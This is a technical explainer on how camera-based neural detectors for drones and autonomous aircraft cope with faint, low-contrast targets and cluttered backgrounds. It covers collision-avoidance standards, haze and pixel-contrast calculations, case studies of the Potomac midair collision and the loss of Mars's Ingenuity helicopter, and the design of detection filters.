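# Robustness of learned vision for autonomous aircraft in low contrast and clutter

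## What an aircraft's cameras must find, and why faint targets and busy backgrounds are hard

An autonomous aircraft flies without a pilot steering it from moment to moment. Most are small drones that inspect, survey or deliver, and a few are big enough to carry cargo or passengers. All of them need a substitute for a pilot's eyes, and many use cameras connected to a neural network, a program that learns from many example images. Such networks do well on large, sharp objects in good light. They do worse when an object barely differs in brightness from its background, or when the background is full of detail. Both conditions are common in flight, and the objects that matter most are often the smallest in the picture.

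### The things to be found

Finding other aircraft is the hardest of the visual tasks and the one researchers have measured most. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the cameras the ownship, and another aircraft that might come too close to it the intruder. The detect and avoid function finds intruders and steers the ownship clear of them. It has to find them while there is still time to turn away. At those distances, an intruder appears as a handful of slightly dim pixels, according to Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021), in *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*.

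A runway is easier to spot because it is large and has a known shape, but the network must locate its edges precisely enough for the aircraft to steer by them. A delivery drone may need only a clear patch of ground, as long as nobody is standing on it. Wires and crane jibs are long but very thin, and a wire can be narrower than one pixel and still bring down an aircraft. A drone must detect people and vehicles on the ground if it is searching for them or might have to land quickly.

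A radar needs its own transmitter, antenna and power supply, and a small drone can carry little extra weight. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, which is why Martin and colleagues call vision the preferred choice for small and medium drones. Detecting other aircraft by their radio signals would be simpler still, but not all of them transmit. Many airliners and light aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries from radar and from other aircraft, and many also broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. Some gliders, balloons and older light aircraft have neither, and installed equipment may not be transmitting, so the camera is needed to find aircraft that nothing else has reported.

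### How a detector turns pixels into reports

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one spot in one colour. A neural detector passes this grid through many layers. Each layer multiplies neighbouring numbers by stored weights, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer. The early layers usually come to respond to edges and spots, and later ones to larger arrangements, such as a wing joined to a fuselage. The detector outputs a list of rectangles, or boxes, each with a label ("aircraft", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

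Training sets the network's weights. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images, and a training program repeatedly compares the network's boxes with theirs and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The network learns what an aircraft looks like only from these examples, so its accuracy depends on how closely the training images resemble the scenes it later processes. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. A network trained on clear skies over one region may miss aircraft in haze over another, and its output may not show the error. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such boxes contain real objects, especially in conditions missing from the training images.

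Someone must then choose a threshold, the score below which the system ignores a box. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with one intruder in each. At a high threshold, the detector reports 900 boxes, of which 810 are real aircraft. Its recall, the share of real targets that it reports, is 81%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real targets, is 90%. At a lower threshold, it might report 1,500 boxes, of which 930 are real, so recall rises to 93% and precision falls to 62%. Mean average precision, or mAP, summarizes this trade-off in a single score from 0 to 1. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, averaged across the kinds of object.

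A false alarm is a report of a target that isn't there, and even a low rate per image can produce many in an hour. A camera taking 10 images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so one false box per thousand images makes 36 false alarms an hour, each of which could make the aircraft swerve. Unlike most test sets, most hours of flight contain no intruder. A detection range therefore means little without the false alarm rate. For example, among the earlier methods that Martin and colleagues review, one had a reported range of around 6 km but no stated false alarm rate, and another had a range of at least 1,540 m with no false alarms, so readers cannot tell which is better.

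Tracking is the usual defence. A tracker links boxes from one image to the next and raises an alert only when something persists in a plausible way. It can also keep following a target through a few images in which the detector misses it. Waiting for persistence delays the alert. Tracking works best against errors that come and go at random, and it helps less with a rock that resembles an aircraft, because the rock will probably resemble one in the next image too.

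### Too little signal, or too many false ones

Low contrast and clutter often occur together, but they are different problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

Apparent contrast, measured at the camera, is the difference in brightness between target and background divided by the background's brightness. When it is low, the target's pixels hardly differ from their neighbours, and the camera's random noise may be as large as the difference. Even a well-trained method then has little to detect. Contrast is low in haze, or when a pale aircraft flies against pale cloud. In one sequence that Martin and colleagues filmed, the approaching aircraft alternated between darker and brighter than the cloudy sky, so its contrast must have come close to zero at each change. Even the people labelling the images had to judge where the aircraft's centre was when haze or poor contrast blurred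 its outline.

Clutter is background detail that hides a target or resembles one. Roofs, wave crests and cloud edges produce small bright or dark patches about the size of a distant aircraft. Even a target with fairly good contrast can disappear among them, because its outline merges with the lines behind it.

Lowering the detection threshold helps the detector pick up faint targets, but over busy ground it also produces many false detections. An intruder below the horizon, seen against ground or water instead of sky, can be both faint and surrounded by clutter. No single threshold works equally well for that intruder and for one in clear sky.

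### Why motion does not give the intruder away

Movement is often not enough to reveal the intruders that matter most, although a moving speck stands out even in a cluttered scene.

Suppose an ownship is flying north at 50 metres per second and an intruder is flying west at the same speed, and both will reach the same point in 60 seconds. Each is 3 km from that point, so the ownship's camera records the intruder 45 degrees to the right of the nose. Thirty seconds later, each has 1.5 km to go. Both distances have halved, so the angle is still 45 degrees, and it stays there until they collide. An aircraft that stays at the same position in the image may therefore be on a collision course, while one that drifts steadily will pass in front or behind.

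An intruder's apparent size grows quickly only in the last seconds before impact, which is too late to help much. Apparent size roughly doubles each time the distance halves, so in this example the intruder takes the first 30 seconds to double in size, then grows fivefold between 5 seconds and 1 second before impact. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this the "blossom effect" and warns pilots about it.

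The geometry holds only while both aircraft keep a constant course and speed, and every turn or shake of the ownship shifts the whole image. Below the horizon, ground fairly close behind an intruder slides past as the ownship advances, which leaves some relative motion to exploit, but there is almost none against a distant sky or skyline.

This rules out, or at least badly weakens, frame differencing, a popular method that subtracts one image from the next and keeps what changed. Martin and colleagues expect it to fail on a true collision course, and expect the same of networks trained on moving targets. That distribution shift would be hard to avoid, because footage of aircraft flying past is far easier to collect than footage of aircraft flying straight at the camera. To film an approaching aircraft safely, they put the camera on the ground under the approach path at Archerfield Airport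 in Australia and recorded a light twin-engined aircraft coming in to land. That gave 15 sequences and 55,521 images. In the seven sequences with only one aircraft, an older type of detector that needs no training found it at an average distance of 1,635 m with no false alarms. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold afterwards as the lowest that gave no false alarms on this dataset, and because a fixed camera looking up at the sky captures little of the clutter that a flying camera captures looking down.

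### Clutter: the collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. As part of a year-long investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed what each crew could have seen. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how investigators combined flight recorder and radar data with laser scans of both types of cockpit, recreated the views in a commercial flight simulator, and compared them with footage from moonless night flights along the same routes.

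About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was then some 6.5 nautical miles away. Through their night vision goggles, it appeared as a dot of light with a soft halo, and four other airplanes were lined up in the same part of the sky. The brightest dot was not necessarily the nearest airplane. The instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong airplane. For most of the remaining time, the jet was a small light low on the horizon among the city lights. Fifteen seconds before impact, it appeared just above a brightly lit hotel and barely moved in the crew's view. By then it was also outside the goggles' 40-degree field of view for anyone looking straight ahead.

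The jet's crew had the same trouble seeing the helicopter. A dense array of steady and flashing lights surrounded it until about 10 seconds before the collision, when it emerged against the dark river. The FAA estimates that noticing an aircraft, recognising the danger, reacting and having the airplane respond takes about 12.5 seconds, so by that estimate the crew had too little time left once the background cleared. The flight recorder shows that they pulled back on the controls about one second before impact.

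People were looking, but not always in the right place or with attention to spare. The jet's pilots were lining up with the runway at low height. The helicopter's instructor expected traffic from the right, where most of it came from, and the controller gave no direction when he asked a second time whether the instructor had the jet in sight. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on human performance, Bramble (2026) lists six factors that limited the helicopter crew's ability to see and avoid the jet. The limits of perception are only one of them; others include workload and poor radio reception.

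The investigators placed the probable cause of the accident in the system rather than in a failure of eyesight. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed the route as required, and had let traffic depend on pilots keeping themselves apart by eye. The investigators also cited the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, an overloaded control tower, and altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots as causes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

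Banning (2026) acknowledges flaws in the reconstructed views in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the investigator-in-charge's presentation. In the simulator, certain landmarks were too bright and the jet's lighting did not work, so the animation used a Boeing 737 instead. Even so, the footage from the night flights makes the general picture hard to doubt.

No trained detector was involved in the accident, so it doesn't show how well one would have performed. A camera system would not have shared the instructor's expectations or the narrow view through his goggles, but it would have faced the same small, nearly motionless target against the same lights. Martin and colleagues describe an implied requirement that drones avoid collisions at least as well as a human pilot does. That is a low standard for crowded airspace, because Australian investigators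 concluded in a 1991 study quoted by the NTSB that a pilot's unaided lookout is reliable enough only as a last resort.

### Low contrast: Ingenuity's last flight

NASA sent Ingenuity, a small helicopter, to Mars to make up to five test flights, and it made 72. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a simple vertical hop to 12 metres to hover and take pictures. It began its descent 19 seconds after take-off, and by 32 seconds it was on the ground and out of contact. Pictures that reached Earth six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

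The Ingenuity helicopter, built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), navigated using a camera that pointed straight down. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) explains that an algorithm tracked rocks, ridges and other features from image to image and used their apparent motion to help estimate the aircraft's position and speed. The algorithm needed only some visible texture to track, unlike a learned detector, which is trained on images to recognise categories of object. It was designed for flat, pebbly ground, but by January 2024 the helicopter had reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples.

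The project's chief engineer said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system began having trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what the landing gear was designed for. About 20 seconds after take-off on Flight 72, the system could no longer find enough features to track. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the most likely sequence is that the resulting errors made the helicopter land with high sideways speed on the slope of a ripple, which made it pitch and roll. The sudden change of attitude then overloaded the spinning blades, and they snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

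The engineers had limited data and said that more than one scenario fits it. The steep slopes may have contributed to the navigation errors, and earlier damage or fatigue may have weakened the blades. The engineers were most confident about the loss of usable texture.

Ingenuity's case is only loosely comparable to detect-and-avoid, because the helicopter needed to find any detail on the ground, while a detect-and-avoid camera must find one object against a background. In both cases, though, the image itself can contain too little information. Better software can extract more from a weak signal, and the investigators recommended navigation that copes with terrain of few features, but a learned system over the same sand would still have started from the same nearly blank images.

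## Working out the range, size and contrast at which a target must be seen

Engineers start a camera's specification from a tolerable risk of collision. They use that risk to work out the distance at which the system must already be tracking an intruding aircraft. They then calculate how many pixels the aircraft must cover at that distance and choose a lens and image sensor to match. They must also specify a minimum contrast, because an aircraft that covers enough pixels can still be too faint to detect.

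### From collision risk to range

For small drones, the risk figure comes from F3442, a specification that the standards body ASTM International first published in 2020. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), applies to drones up to 25 ft (8 m) across that fly below 100 knots, usually at low altitude, where they should meet a small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It applies by day and night, in clear air and in cloud, and leaves the choice of sensors to the designer. It does not cover birds, terrain or obstacles. It defines a measure of risk for encounters between two drones but does not yet set a limit.

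A near mid-air collision happens when two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other. Well clear is the wider separation at which little risk of collision remains. The previous (2023) edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* sets the well-clear boundary at 2,000 ft (610 m) horizontally and 250 ft (76 m) vertically.

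The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision in an encounter when the drone uses its avoidance system, divided by the probability when it does not. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 100 near mid-air collisions when the drone ignores the intruder and 30 when it tries to avoid it, the risk ratio is 0.30. The 30 include any that the drone caused by turning into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it. A second ratio is calculated the same way for losses of well clear, so a system cannot pass by leaving every manoeuvre to the last moment.

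In the 2023 edition, the risk ratio must be at most 0.18 for intruders that broadcast their position by ADS-B and 0.30 for those that do not. The limits for loss of well clear are 0.40 and 0.50. The whole system therefore has to prevent at least 70% of near mid-air collisions with intruders that do not broadcast. Airliners already do better with TCAS, which warns pilots and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in simulations, TCAS reduces collision risk about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. That is a risk ratio of roughly 0.125, but TCAS relies on the other aircraft's transponder.

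The limits may change. The 2025 edition introduced probabilistic definitions of loss of well clear and of a stand-in for mid-air collision. Two months later, ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a work item, proposed guidance on those definitions and a review of the risk ratios.

To get from a ratio to a range, engineers can simulate many encounters, vary the distance at which the system starts to follow the intruder, and look for the shortest distance that still meets the limit. The answer depends on the drone as much as on the camera. After flying three different sensors, NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concluded that every combination of sensor, aircraft and airspace needs its own assessment of risk ratio. Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*,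 reproduce five of the minimum ranges from the 2020 edition of F3442:

| Drone's cruise speed | Drone's turn rate | Minimum range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 63° per second | 1,222 m |
| 60 knots | 10.5° per second | 963 m |
| 60 knots | 31.5° per second | 703 m |
| 90 knots | 7° per second | 1,018 m |
| 90 knots | 21° per second | 666 m |

All five assume that the drone can climb or descend at 250 to 500 ft per minute. At the stated range, the system must have at least a 95% chance of continuously following the intruder (the probability of track). Its distance estimate must be within 15% of the true distance, and its error in angular rate must not exceed 0.9 degrees per second. Ghosh and colleagues claim that their detector meets the two shortest ranges.

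At 60 knots, tripling the turn rate cuts the required range by 260 m and may cost less than a better camera. The slowest drone needs the longest range even though it turns fastest, because after turning it must still fly clear. A drone takes about 10 seconds to fly 500 ft at 30 knots, compared with 5 seconds at 60 knots. Faster aircraft can also approach slow drones from behind, so the FAA's *PANCAS Final Report* concludes that slow drones need long-range detection in every direction.

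Angular rate is the speed at which the direction to the intruder changes. It is close to zero on a collision course, so an error in measuring it makes a collision hard to tell from a miss. For two aircraft on straight courses, it is approximately the relative speed times the miss distance (how far apart they will pass), divided by the square of the range. At a range of 700 m and a relative speed of 60 m/s, an error of 0.9 degrees per second produces an error of 128 m in the miss distance, close to the 152 m that defines a near mid-air collision. At 1,400 m, the error is more than 500 m. A camera with twice the range is therefore of limited use unless it also measures direction more precisely.

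### From range to pixels and seconds

Two formulas connect the range to the camera:

time available = range / closing speed

pixels on target = focal length in pixels × target size / range

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) applies both formulas to a drone with six cameras. Its detector, an extended version of AirTrack, needs 14 pixels along the intruder's frontal diagonal for a 95% probability of track. With the drone's lenses, an intruder covers 14 pixels at a distance of 163.2 times its diagonal, which implies a focal length of about 2,285 pixels (163.2 × 14).

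One intruder was a six-rotor drone with a calculated diagonal of 1.76 m, which gives a reliable range of 287 m. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, that leaves 14.35 seconds before collision. The other was a winged drone with a diagonal of about 3.2 m and a reliable range of 525 m. It closed at 40 m/s, which leaves about 13 seconds. The time is only slightly shorter at twice the speed because the winged drone is also nearly twice the size. If the six-rotor drone closed at 40 m/s, the time would be 7.2 seconds.

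The ownship needs that time to confirm the track, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. ViSafe's detector processes eight images a second, so waiting for eight consistent detections would use up one second, or 20 to 40 m of range. The 2023 edition of F3442 requires whoever assembles the system to list all such delays in a timing analysis. Both ViSafe ranges are also shorter than the 610 m radius of the well clear boundary, though that boundary applies only to crewed intruders.

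Crewed intruders are larger but faster. If a light aircraft and a 60-knot drone meet head-on at a combined 170 knots (87 m/s), and the drone starts to track the aircraft at 703 m, the drone is then about one second from the well clear boundary and eight seconds from impact. A system can have such encounters and still meet the standard, because the ratios are averaged over many kinds of encounter and the limit allows half of the losses of well clear to remain.

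The 14-pixel figure may be too low for a target seen against a town. Kapoor and colleagues derived it using a Bell 407 helicopter with a frontal diagonal of 4.27 m. Multiplying that diagonal by 163.2 gives 697 m, almost exactly the 700 m to which Ghosh and colleagues report reliable tracking. But Ghosh and colleagues measured their 700 m on a large collection of recorded flights in which 80% of the targets are above the horizon.

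A diagonal is also a crude measure of size. A Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, has a wingspan of about 11 m, so head-on it is 14 pixels wide at 1,800 m, but most of that width is thin wing. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) gives the Cessna's frontal area as 110 square feet (10.2 square metres), which fills only about 16 pixels at that range. A helicopter of the same pixel width would probably fill more because its body is bulkier.

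The range increases in direct proportion to the lens's focal length, but doubling the focal length while covering the same field of view requires the computer to process four times as many pixels. ViSafe's six cameras already leave 140 of the 360 degrees around the drone uncovered.

### How the air removes contrast

Haze scatters some of the target's light out of the path to the camera. It also scatters daylight into that path, which lays a veil of extra brightness over the target. For a target against the sky at the horizon, the combined effect follows Koschmieder's law:

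C(R) = C0 exp(−3.912 R / V)

Here C0 is the inherent contrast, measured close up, C(R) is the apparent contrast at range R, and V is the visibility. The horizon sky is already as bright as a very long column of hazy air, so haze doesn't change its brightness but shifts the target's brightness towards that of the sky. The number 3.912 comes from defining visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2%, since exp(−3.912) is 0.02.

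A target with an inherent contrast of 0.3 has an apparent contrast of about 0.23 at 700 m when the visibility is 10 km, and 0.12 when it is 3 km. The target covers the same number of pixels in both cases. Underhill and colleagues use a different convention, defining visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. This makes the constant 2.996 and the contrast at 700 m in 3 km visibility 0.15. A specification needs to state which convention it uses.

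Against terrain, haze brightens the background as well. Light from the target and light from the ground right next to it in the image pass through the same air between the target and the camera, so both lose the same fraction and gain the same veil. The difference between them shrinks as it would against the sky. But the veil also makes the background brighter, which lowers the contrast further. The general form is:

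C(R) = C0 / [1 + K (exp(3.912 R / V) − 1)]

K is the brightness of the horizon sky divided by the brightness of the background seen from the target's position. When the two are equal, K is 1 and the formula reduces to Koschmieder's law. Ground is usually darker than the sky. If the sky is four times as bright as the ground, the same inherent contrast of 0.3 drops to 0.13 at 700 m when visibility is 10 km, and to 0.04 when visibility is 3 km.

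A low-flying intruder seen against the ground can stand out more than one seen against the sky, because inherent contrast also depends on the background. An aircraft half as bright as the horizon sky has an inherent contrast of 0.5 against the sky, where it looks dark, and 1 against ground a quarter as bright as the sky, where it looks pale. At 700 m in 10 km visibility, its apparent contrast is 0.44 against the ground and 0.38 against the sky. In 3 km visibility the order reverses, with 0.14 against the ground and 0.20 against the sky. If the aircraft is exactly as bright as its background, C0 is zero and its apparent contrast is zero however clear the air is.

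### Targets smaller than a pixel

A pixel records the average brightness of everything within it. If a target fills a quarter of the pixel, the pixel's contrast is a quarter of the target's apparent contrast, because the background fills the rest.

With ViSafe's focal length, one pixel covers 0.79 m at a distance of 1,800 m. A wing 20 cm thick, seen from the front, fills about a quarter of the pixel's height. If the wing's inherent contrast is 0.3 and the visibility is 10 km, haze reduces the contrast to 0.15, and sharing the pixel with the sky reduces it further, to just under 0.04. Most of the Cessna's 14 pixels would be this faint.

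Once a target is smaller than a pixel, doubling the range cuts the fraction of the pixel it fills, and therefore its contrast, to a quarter, even without haze. A wire still spans the pixel lengthwise, so doubling the range only halves its contrast. But a wire 1 cm thick already fills less than a quarter of a pixel at 100 m. Slight lens blur or camera vibration spreads the signal over neighbouring pixels and lowers the contrast further.

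### Noise and clutter

How easily a target with a contrast of 0.04 can be found, if at all, depends on what else varies in the image. The signal-to-noise ratio is the difference in brightness between target and background divided by the noise, which is the random variation of a pixel. Because light arrives as photons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons in one exposure will vary by about 100, the square root, from one image to the next. A contrast of 0.04 is then a difference of 400 electrons, and the ratio is 4. If the same pixel collects only 100 electrons at dusk, the difference is 4, the noise is 10 and the ratio is 0.4. Averaging several pixels or images improves the ratio because random errors partly cancel.

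The signal-to-clutter ratio divides the same difference by the standard deviation of brightness in the surrounding background, which measures how much the brightness varies from place to place. If brightness varies by 1% across a clear sky and 20% across farmland, a contrast of 0.13 gives a ratio of 13 against the sky and 0.65 against the farmland. Collecting more light does not improve the ratio against farmland, because the variation comes from real objects such as hedges and roofs.

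Both ratios are useful for comparing cameras or scenes, but neither fully predicts whether a detector will find the target. The signal-to-noise ratio leaves out background detail. The signal-to-clutter ratio reduces it to one number, so a gradually brightening cloud can have the same ratio as a field of white rocks, although only the rocks look like distant aircraft. This ratio also depends on how large an area the engineer counts as surroundings. An intruder just above the skyline can get a poor ratio only because that area includes both bright sky and dark ground. A trained network also uses shape and, in some designs, movement, which neither ratio measures.

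Engineers have to measure the detector's performance against each background. Ghosh and colleagues did this without the final filter that rejects false alarms, and found a recall of 0.63 above the horizon and 0.38 below it, with a precision of 0.94 in both cases. These figures combine targets at all distances in the test set, but they show that a single average can hide a large difference in recall between backgrounds.

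### How far human pilots see

Human pilots are the usual standard of comparison, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory has modelled their lookout since the 1980s. J. W. Andrews's model, which Underhill and colleagues updated, gives the rate at which a searching pilot is likely to notice another aircraft by daylight:

λ = β (A / R²) exp(−2.996 R / V)

A is the area that the other aircraft presents to the pilot, so A/R² measures how large it looks. The exponential is Koschmieder's law again, with the 5% convention. The model therefore multiplies apparent size by contrast, which is roughly how a target too small to fill a pixel affects that pixel's value. The search effectiveness, β, comes from flight tests. Andrews found a value of 17,000 for pilots who had not been alerted to the traffic. Adding up λ over each second of the approach gives a total Q, and the probability that the pilot has seen the aircraft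 by the end of that time is 1 − exp(−Q).

Two Cessna 172s approaching head-on at 100 knots each are 1,286 m apart 12.5 seconds before impact, which is the FAA's estimate of the time a pilot needs to avoid a collision. If a pilot has been searching that part of the sky throughout, the formula gives a 41% chance of having seen the other aircraft by then in 10 km visibility, and 12% in 3 km. For a small drone that presents 0.3 square metres, at the same closing speed, the chance in 10 km visibility is below 2%.

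These figures probably overstate how well pilots spot other aircraft. Andrews warned against applying the model to pilots less attentive than those in his tests, and Underhill and colleagues cite two later studies that found it too optimistic. ASSURE, a university research alliance that the FAA funds, published newer evidence in *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024). Researchers recorded when 137 pilots flying near Cleveland, Mississippi, noticed an airplane, a helicopter or a drone. Eye-tracking glasses showed that less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow range of angles. The researchers also simulated encounters with a β of 2,859, about a sixth of Andrews's value, which would lower the 41% in the Cessna example to 8%. The report was still awaiting FAA review when ASSURE released it.

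ASSURE also states that pilots of crewed aircraft typically cannot see a small drone, so the drone has to do all the avoiding.

Underhill and colleagues simulated encounters between two crewed aircraft, in which each pilot can avoid the other aircraft. In roughly the poorest visibility that visual flight rules allow, the simulated pilots achieved risk ratios between 0.004 and 0.24, all better than the 0.30 that the F3442 standard allows a drone. The researchers still consider the standard safe enough, because a near mid-air collision is less likely to become a real one when one of the aircraft is a small drone. They put that chance at 2.5% for two crewed aircraft and at 0.1% or less for a drone and a crewed aircraft. Multiplying the risk ratios by these chances gives 0.0001 to 0.006 for the pilots and 0.00018 to 0.0003 for the drone.

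The best simulated pilots therefore still do slightly better than the drone. But their manoeuvres were chosen by software with perfect knowledge of the intruder's position and speed, and no real pilot has that knowledge. ASSURE reaches the same conclusion about the standard from its own flights and simulations. The argument depends on the drone being small, so it doesn't apply to an autonomous aircraft large enough to carry passengers.

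In those simulations, visibility affected the results more than search effectiveness did. Visibility also limits cameras. Each ViSafe pixel spans about 1.5 arc minutes, coarser than the 1 arc minute that Andrews's model assumes for the eye. A camera's main advantage is that it covers its whole field of view several times a second without fatigue.

### Adding the background and the visibility to the requirement

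The 2023 edition of F3442 requires test encounters with realistic speeds, climb rates and geometry for the airspace in question, but this list does not include backgrounds or weather. The manufacturer separately defines the environmental conditions in which the system must perform, and whoever assembles the system must record in the operator's manual where it falls short. A manufacturer may therefore meet the risk ratio by specifying good weather. That is reasonable as long as the operator keeps the drone on the ground in haze, but it makes the stated conditions as important as the stated range.

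In the examples above, an intruder at 700 m with an inherent contrast of 0.3 had an apparent contrast of 0.23 against the sky on a clear day and 0.04 against dark ground in haze. A requirement to "detect a light aircraft at 700 m" covers both cases, but a camera that easily detects the aircraft in the first case might miss it in the second.

A fuller requirement might call for a 95% probability of track at all ranges within 1,000 m, for a Cessna 172 seen head-on with an inherent contrast of 0.3, in 5 km visibility by the 2% convention. It would also limit false alarms per flight hour, and would apply separately to backgrounds of horizon sky, farmland and built-up ground. If it left out the background and visibility, a test team could choose whichever conditions suited the camera, and an operator could not tell on which days to expect that range.

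## Designing a detector for small, faint aircraft

At the required detection range, an intruder may cover a dozen pixels and differ from its background by only a few percent. Engineers first dealt with this by combining many images, which averages out random noise and leaves a weak but steady signal. Later they trained networks to recognise aircraft by appearance. Most current designs use both methods to some extent and differ mainly in how they use the limited capacity of a small onboard computer.

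### Adding up weak evidence against the sky

The older systems stabilise the image, remove everything larger than a distant aircraft, and wait until enough evidence of an aircraft has built up. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2020) describes a late version for detecting aircraft above the horizon. It uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors to shift each image, cancelling the movements of the aircraft carrying the camera, so a distant object stays at nearly the same pixel.

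A morphological filter then picks out small spots. The bottom-hat version finds dark spots. It replaces each pixel with the brightest value in a small neighbourhood, replaces each pixel of the result with the darkest value in its neighbourhood, and subtracts the original image. For a row of pixels with the values 100, 100, 100, 96, 100, 100, 100 and a neighbourhood three pixels wide, the first step raises the 96 to 100, the second leaves the whole row at 100, and the subtraction gives 4 at the dip and 0 elsewhere. A cloud edge where brightness drops from 100 to 80 and stays there gives 0 throughout. The top-hat filter does the reverse and finds bright spots. Because distant aircraft are usually darker than the sky, James and colleagues used only the bottom-hat filter, so their system would probably miss a sunlit aircraft against grey cloud.

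The filter also responds to noise, and one image is rarely enough to tell noise from an aircraft. The program therefore combines images using a hidden Markov model, a method for tracking something through noisy measurements. It stores a probability for each pixel that the aircraft is there, and another that no aircraft is visible. With each new image, it spreads each pixel's probability over that pixel and its neighbours beside and above, because the aircraft may have moved. It then adds 1 to the filter's output at each pixel, multiplies the pixel's probability by the result, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A filter output of 1 therefore doubles the odds that the aircraft is at that pixel rather than not visible. Ten such images would raise those odds about a thousandfold, before accounting for the probability that spreads to neighbouring pixels.

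This approach, called track-before-detect, uses the evidence from every image, including those in which the target falls just short of the detection threshold. An ordinary tracker loses that evidence because it links only boxes that have already passed the threshold. Track-before-detect takes time, however. Averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of images, so a pixel at dusk with a ratio of 0.4 needs 100 images to reach 4. At 15 images a second that takes 6.7 seconds, during which a light aircraft and a drone closing at 87 m/s come 580 m nearer.

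Broken cloud causes many of the false alarms above the horizon. James and colleagues added a rule that lowers a pixel's score when its neighbours also score highly, since a distant aircraft first appears as about one pixel and cloud fragments usually cover more. They tested it on 15 near-collision encounters between a small drone and a Cessna 172. At the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms on those flights, the average detection range was 2,445 m, compared with 2,227 m for an earlier rule. This is close to 2,593 m, the median range they cite for pilots spotting traffic they knew about, although those pilots missed 14% of the aircraft.

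### Against the ground

After filtering, clear sky leaves few dark spots, but roofs, bushes and cars can leave thousands. These spots persist from one image to the next, so adding up evidence across images strengthens them as much as it strengthens an aircraft. A bottom-hat filter also misses any aircraft that is paler than the ground behind it, because the filter does not respond to pale spots.

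Molloy, Ford and Mejias (2017), in *Detection of aircraft below the horizon for vision-based detect and avoid*, got much better results by using motion. They recorded 63 near-collision encounters between a crewed aircraft with a camera and another flying below its horizon. Their system detected the other aircraft every time, at an average range of 1,890 m, and gave no false alarms in 1.1 hours. It processed over 12 images a second and needed no inertial sensors. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a system that averaged 2.7 an hour would still have a 5% chance of producing none in 1.1 hours.

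The system looked for differences between successive images and passed them to a hidden Markov filter. James, Ford and Molloy (2019) list three weaknesses of this method in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*. It can miss an intruder on a true collision course, which may hardly move against the background, it can mistake a car moving along a road for an aircraft, and its filter could follow only one aircraft at a time. The pilots kept at least 60 m of vertical separation for safety, so none of the 63 encounters was a true collision course.

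James and colleagues replaced the motion step with a network that labels every pixel as aircraft or background. To train it, they traced the aircraft's outline by hand in 17,064 images, mostly from the same series of flights. Their system reports a detection when aircraft pixels appear within the same 10-by-10-pixel area in a set number of successive images. When they required 31 images, about two seconds of video, the system gave no false alarms on ten head-on encounters and detected the aircraft at an average range of 1,560 m. Requiring 16 images lengthened the range but produced 48 false alarms an hour.

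The network also handled some cases in which motion-based detection fails. On two flights, the camera aircraft followed another that was slowly pulling away. The researchers ran these recordings backwards to imitate an approach with little movement against the ground, and the system detected the aircraft at an average of 1,972 m. It rejected every car in four other recordings. But it missed an aircraft that crossed the scene, though the pilots had not noticed that aircraft either. The researchers suspect that the network failed because all its training examples came from head-on encounters.

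These ranges are optimistic. The researchers used a different number of images for each group of flights (31, 15, 19 and 22), each with no false alarms on the test recordings. The network also processed only two images a second on a desktop computer. At that speed, processing 31 images would take over 15 seconds, during which two aircraft closing at 87 m/s would get about 1,350 m closer.

### Why ordinary detectors lose tiny targets

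Simply retraining a popular detector on pictures of aircraft does not work well, because its design suits objects that fill much of the image.

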